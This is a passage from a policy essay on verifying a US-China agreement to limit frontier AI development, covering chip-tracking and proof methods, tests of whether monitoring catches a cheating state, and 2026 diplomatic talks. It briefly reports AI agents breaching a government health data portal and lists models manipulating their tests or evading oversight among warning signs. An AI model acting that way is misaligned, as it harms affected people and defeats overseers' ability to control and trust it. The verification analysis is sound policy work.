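| Cameras and guarded exits at data centres | Usable now | High, under 2 years | Inspectors need continuous access |
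| Confirming that chips are switched off | Usable now | High, under 1 year | All useful work stops too |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Usable now, but weakening | High, under 1 year | New training methods need less communication |
| Location checks | Prototype against a state | High, 2–4 years | Nvidia's tracking tool covers over 100,000 GPUs |
| Attestation by AI chips | Prototype against a state | Medium, 1–4 years | On sale, but weak against physical attack |
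| Recognising work from power use and similar data | Prototype | High, under 2 years | Small demonstrations |
| Network taps that hash traffic | Prototype | Several months for equipment outside the chip | A simulation of the complete gateway |
| Replay of inference | Prototype | No separate estimate | Exact results on several GPU types, but no complete auditing environment |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of answers and test scores | Prototype | No rating | Minutes of proving for models with 13 billion weights |
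| Replay of large training runs between rivals | Research only | Medium, 1–5 years | Tests on small models, without secrecy |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of large training runs | Research only | About 3 years for a proof of concept | A design for proving samples |
| Sealed guarantee processors and locks | Research only | Medium, 2–5 years | Designs |

Results since 2024 change some of the estimates. Inference replay has overtaken the older idea of training replay. Location checks are also spreading faster than expected, at least for export control. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) reports that the company Lucid Computing is developing software that uses a chip's protected environment to show which model the chip is running or whether it is training one. The software still relies on the chip's security.

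The estimate of several months for equipment outside the chip looks too short for a complete system. A company might build a network tap that quickly, but rivals would still have to examine it, test it and install it in each other's data centres.

All these periods start when somebody commits people and money. A method that needed two to four years in 2024 may need just as long today if nobody has worked on it. Fist and colleagues list verification technology among seven areas where they think the United States should prepare now.

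### Letting inspectors in instead

If governments needed an agreement sooner, they could make up for immature technology by giving inspectors more access. At the extreme, inspectors could read the code that runs on the chips, which requires almost no new research. They might also see the model's design and weights. Scher and Thiergart warn that in some situations where states would want a treaty, this could be among a government's most sensitive information, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons.

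Inspectors could limit their exposure to secrets by reading the code only once. They would record the data centre's power use and network traffic while it ran its normal, permitted work, and afterwards check only whether new readings matched. But a large software update would change the readings, and the inspectors would have to read the code again. They could also live at the site and have little contact with their own government, though they would still know the secrets when they left.

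Slow links between groups of chips can hinder split training without anyone having to read code. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but slow ones to everything else. If each chip produced 2,000 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, the group would need to send out about one megabyte a second. At that speed, sending the 200-gigabyte update from the earlier example of split training would take more than two days, and a training run might need 100,000 such updates.

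The limit is much weaker against newer training methods. If developers compressed the updates a hundredfold and exchanged them only once every 100 steps, all the transfers would take about 23 days. The limit would also block some permitted work, such as making images and videos, which needs faster connections.

Even a simple count of a state's chips reveals how many it has and where it keeps them. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors can later visit the data centres without seeing anything else. This is cheap to arrange before construction but expensive afterwards.

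### Tests before anyone relies on it

Daley proposes joint tests of what each system can detect, what it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. He wants the parties to agree beforehand on what the attackers can do, disclose who pays for the tests, have independent teams repeat them, and publish the margins of error. Government agencies, AI developers, chip makers and outside scientists could begin with separate national or unofficial exercises. The programme would need at least five kinds of test for a system that might have to stop a great power from cheating.

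To test the monitoring, one team would run harmless jobs that imitate forbidden ones in a monitored data centre, without telling the inspectors when. A few detections would prove little. If the system detected ten out of ten independent test violations, the testers could be 95% confident only that it detects more than 74% of such violations. To show with the same confidence that it detects more than 95%, it would have to detect 59 in a row. Even that result would apply only to the kinds of cheating the team had tried.

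To test whether a verifier could steal secrets, the prover would hide a random key in its data, and a team acting as a hostile verifier would try to recover it through the permitted reports. The team should be able to make thousands of requests and combine the answers with satellite images and other outside information, because tiny leaks may add up to a large one over a year.

*Physical attack.* Specialists would take equipment chosen at random from the production line and try to open its seals, extract its keys and alter it. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on evading the monitoring, so withstanding attacks by a small university team would not be enough to pass this test.

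The monitoring system would have to run for months in a busy data centre where nobody was cheating. This would show how often disk failures, software updates and human mistakes cause false alarms, and whether the monitoring slows normal work.

In a complete exercise, teams from both sides would respond to a simulated alarm by requesting data, carrying out an inspection and reaching a final judgement. The seismologists' trials served a similar purpose, but an AI programme would need to repeat its exercises much more often, since new chips and training methods could make a result irrelevant within a year.

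Publishing every detail of the tests would show cheats how to evade detection. Daley suggests that a panel trusted by both governments carry out the most sensitive tests, keep the methods secret, and report only its conclusions and how much uncertainty remains.

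## Would the leading AI powers agree to it now?

The leading AI powers probably would not agree to it now. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had accepted foreign monitoring of its data centres or limits on the AI it may develop. Both governments say humans should stay in control of AI, but they disagree about who should write the rules, and the American government is determined to keep its lead.

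### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The talks grew out of President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Officials held a first dialogue on AI in September, during a round of trade negotiations, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi made a state visit to Washington later that month, and he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua, China's official news agency, reported in *Urgent* (2026) that the next round would be in November.

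The US and Chinese governments use different names for the subject of their talks. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", according to the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name doesn't mean that the two sides are discussing the superintelligence that the MIRI draft would ban.

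Ben Berkowitz of Axios noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the channel was still not operating in mid-November and that senior officials were relying on direct contact. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. He suggested that one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. The example is realistic, since OpenAI's agents had recently breached an Australian government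 health data portal.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to VOA, no written statement from the meeting included the agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

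The understanding is broader than the November 2024 agreement on AI in nuclear command and control, which Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) had recommended building on. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance.

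It is uncertain whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Bessent had expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. But he and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who had discussed the incident channel in September, did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI at the summit. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays an early December report in the South China Morning Post, describes the status of both the dialogue and the channel as unclear. Officials may have met elsewhere, but there is no sign of a published result.

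None of these arrangements limits what AI systems either country may build, and none provides for verification. The military understanding restricts a use of AI, but both countries could comply with it while training models of any size.

### Joint guardrails and tighter chip controls

Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". At a press conference after the Shenzhen summit, however, he announced "joint guardrails" with China and said he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, though not at the cost of "trillions of dollars of value". He also said that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*, Epoch Times). These statements suggest that he might accept a narrow agreement with China, but probably not an international agency that could halt training runs in the United States.

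In the week of the summit, the American government also tightened its chip controls with a Commerce Department rule covering Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will give more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or certain other countries. The limit is about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed earlier for hidden sites, 750 chips could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, more than twice the MIRI draft's cap for a new model. The rule might slow China's largest projects, but it would not keep Chinese companies below that cap.

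The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi. The Commerce Department bureau that issued it says officials wrote it at the direction of the National Security Council and the Treasury, whose secretary also leads the AI talks (BIS, 2026). China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Data centres will have to keep records of who owns their customers, and a treaty's chip register would also need such records. But the United States imposed the rule to stay ahead, and China has no say in it. That may make Chinese officials more suspicious of any later request to count their chips.

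Xi wants the United Nations to take a leading role in regulating AI, and the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. But Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that China also wants to build an alternative set of institutions. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai that July. It soon had 37 members, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. The United States leads a rival group, Pax Silica, which aims to protect the AI supply chain from dependence on China. The two-member council in the MIRI draft fits neither government's stated policy, although equal status with the United States might appeal to Beijing.

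China's rules on frontier risks deal with testing and reporting more than with the pace of development. Chinese frameworks, like new laws in California and New York, require companies to report serious incidents quickly, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva. China does not yet have a comprehensive AI law, though Beijing said in May that it was speeding up work on one.

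Some of China's senior AI advisers reject a general slowdown. Gao Wen, a member of the national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount." He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese research institute on AI strategy, thinks evidence and the market should determine the pace, and wants compulsory incident reporting like aviation's. The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, pointed out that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross a limit, as happened with GPT-6 Astra. That would make Gao's restriction hard to apply.

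Not every Chinese expert is wary of monitoring. Dong Ting, also at Tsinghua, wrote an August 2026 article titled *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*.

### What the developers have asked for

According to Fist and colleagues, "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter from AI company employees, asked the American government to develop the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Signatories did not have to agree that a slowdown should start immediately, which may help explain why more than 1,300 people signed.

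Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed action inside companies, then among companies and governments, and finally worldwide, including with China. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies. But he also wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows, and should therefore make that lead as large as possible. Anthropic's earlier paper *2028* (2026) similarly calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead.

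Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the September essay. *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, from the Turkish site DonanımHaber, reports that Amodei and Altman published further essays on 30 November. Both said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Amodei called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. Such a limit might benefit the companies already ahead, so other governments will not simply take their word that it is necessary.

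On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord has no legal force and no Chinese signatory, and it doesn't limit any capability. Its signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. The word "will" appears only in a promise to meet regularly and set standards. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares the accord with the agreements that American officials negotiate to protect national security when foreigners invest in US companies. By law, officials must be able to verify and enforce those agreements.

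### When would a leader and a follower both gain?

A country with a secure lead could slow down alone, at least for a while. If the leader is eight months ahead and the follower keeps its usual pace, the leader could stop for eight months, or work at half speed for sixteen, before the follower drew level. mtslive's blog post *America First* asks whether the United States could use such a lead to pace AI without China. An eight-month lead would not cover the ten-year pause discussed earlier, and a follower can often catch up faster by learning from the leader's models. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) says that even a few months could be an important advantage if AI progress accelerates.

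For a longer pause, the leader needs the follower's agreement, and the terms depend on what each expects from a race. An adapted version of Gan's formula for two equal rivals illustrates this. Suppose the leader is sure it would win all the strategic control, while the follower is sure it would catch up and get half. They negotiate over a pause that would divide control in a fixed proportion, for example through limits on chip holdings that preserve part of the lead. A side whose share is *s* values the pause at 0.9 × (1 + 4*s*) − 0.2.

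If racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, it is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the leader and 0.8 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.6 to the follower. The leader will accept a pause only if it keeps at least 69% of the control, and the follower only if it gets at least 25%. These minimum shares add up to 94%, so a bargain is just possible.

| Risk of catastrophe both expect from a race | Smallest share the leader accepts | Smallest share the follower accepts | Total | Can they agree? |
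|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42% | 8% | 50% | Yes, with plenty of room |
| 20% | 69% | 25% | 94% | Only just |
| 10% | 83% | 33% | 117% | No |

The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that monitoring prevents cheating, but it shows two ways out of a deadlock. Both governments could become more worried about the race, or they could agree on who would win it. The deadlock arises when both are optimistic about their chances. Even at 10%, the follower would accept any share if it expected to lose completely, and the leader would accept 33% if it expected its lead to disappear.

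There are signs that both are. Bessent says the United States is ahead and that China is probably many years behind in chips. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. David Feith argues in a Hudson Institute paper that America's advantage in computing power will last only if policy preserves it, and he wants strict export controls to do so. Feith may be right about the chips. Export controls would help a treaty if they convinced Beijing that it could not catch up, but not if they encouraged both sides to keep racing.

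Even a large lead may not make Washington willing to slow down. Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that fear of China rests partly on advantages that matter little at the frontier. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to use it on. It has many engineers, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese models have stayed months behind on general benchmarks. If Qian is right, the US government will keep finding new reasons to feel threatened and will keep postponing a slowdown until it is further ahead.

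China may also want something different from the AI race. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution scholar, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a tool and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). A government without that goal would give up less by accepting a cap on the largest training runs, but it might also see less danger in them and so have less reason to let foreign inspectors in.

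### A ban, a brake or a hotline

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate an international prohibition. Writing in Persuasion, he argues that no country has an interest in anyone building AI that could overpower every government, including its own. In the table's terms, he expects a race to be so risky that almost any division of control would be better. He admits that Washington has little enthusiasm for international cooperation, but says people were just as doubtful about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. He also says that more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have called for binding limits.

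Miotti thinks monitoring is feasible because few companies can make advanced chips and satellites can easily track large data centres. Satellites can track the largest sites, but a state could exceed the MIRI cap many times over at a smaller site that they might miss. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* puts more weight on inspectors who work inside laboratories and data centres and question the staff. But such inspections expose the secrets that governments most want to protect, so the obstacle is serious even if it is only political.

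A more limited proposal comes from Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body against money laundering. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), she argues that the two countries only need to agree on which catastrophes to prevent, such as AI that replicates itself, evades oversight or enables biological attacks. They could still disagree about values and how fast AI should advance. They would choose warning signs in advance, and both would slow or pause specified kinds of development if those signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than the safeguards.

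Her warning signs include:

- rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself;
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests;
- sharp improvement in dangerous biological or cyber skills;
- unusual increases in the use of computing power;
- development methods that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing.

This would avoid a permanent cap, and a government that considers the danger remote would give up little by signing. Wagman accepts that verification cannot be perfect, but wants cheating to be detectable and the consequences to be serious enough to deter it. But with methods that are nearly ready, rivals could confirm only the increase in computing power. The rest depends on evidence from inside the companies, and even friendly analysts disagree about how much AI has accelerated research. Just when they needed to slow down, the two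 governments would probably argue about whether a warning sign had appeared.

McGuire told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the US-China relationship can support. He still thinks dialogue is useful because it could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes him as favouring safety agreements that would constrain China's AI development and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Brookings considers such agreements too much like arms control for the next phase of the talks. Chan, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

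Governments can also reduce risks without a joint limit. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the two countries work on safety in parallel, each for its own security, and share some information about threats and ways of testing models. This approach is much easier to begin because neither side would have to prove that it had slowed down. But if one country concluded that only a slowdown was safe, its rival could still carry on.

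McGuire's view fits the evidence of the past few months best. A hotline that both governments announced was still not working seven weeks later, and a definition of "incident" is much easier to negotiate than a compute cap. A serious accident could change that quickly, because the bargain in the table depends heavily on how dangerous the two governments think a race would be.

### Preparing the option

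Chinese and Western researchers have started to work out what a verified agreement might involve. On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve of them. The paper examines how to turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that another country can check, and discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

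The methods from earlier sections fit these headings fairly well. Inspections, audits and interviews are forms of *oversight*, zero-knowledge proofs are the clearest example of *proof*, and network taps and security features in chips are part of the *infrastructure* AI runs on.

Shih and colleagues stress that some of the mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and contact with governments and industry. They also consider how to develop the technology so that both sides trust it. A tool designed only by American engineers would raise the same suspicions in Beijing as an American chip.

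The paper does not bind either government, but the two could discuss its subject in their official dialogue. IFP, the think tank that published the report by Fist and colleagues, recommends using the talks to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. It also suggests that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. None of this requires Washington or Beijing to decide now whether it would ever accept a limit. For the incident channel, Gong suggests a smaller start, in which the two sides first agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.
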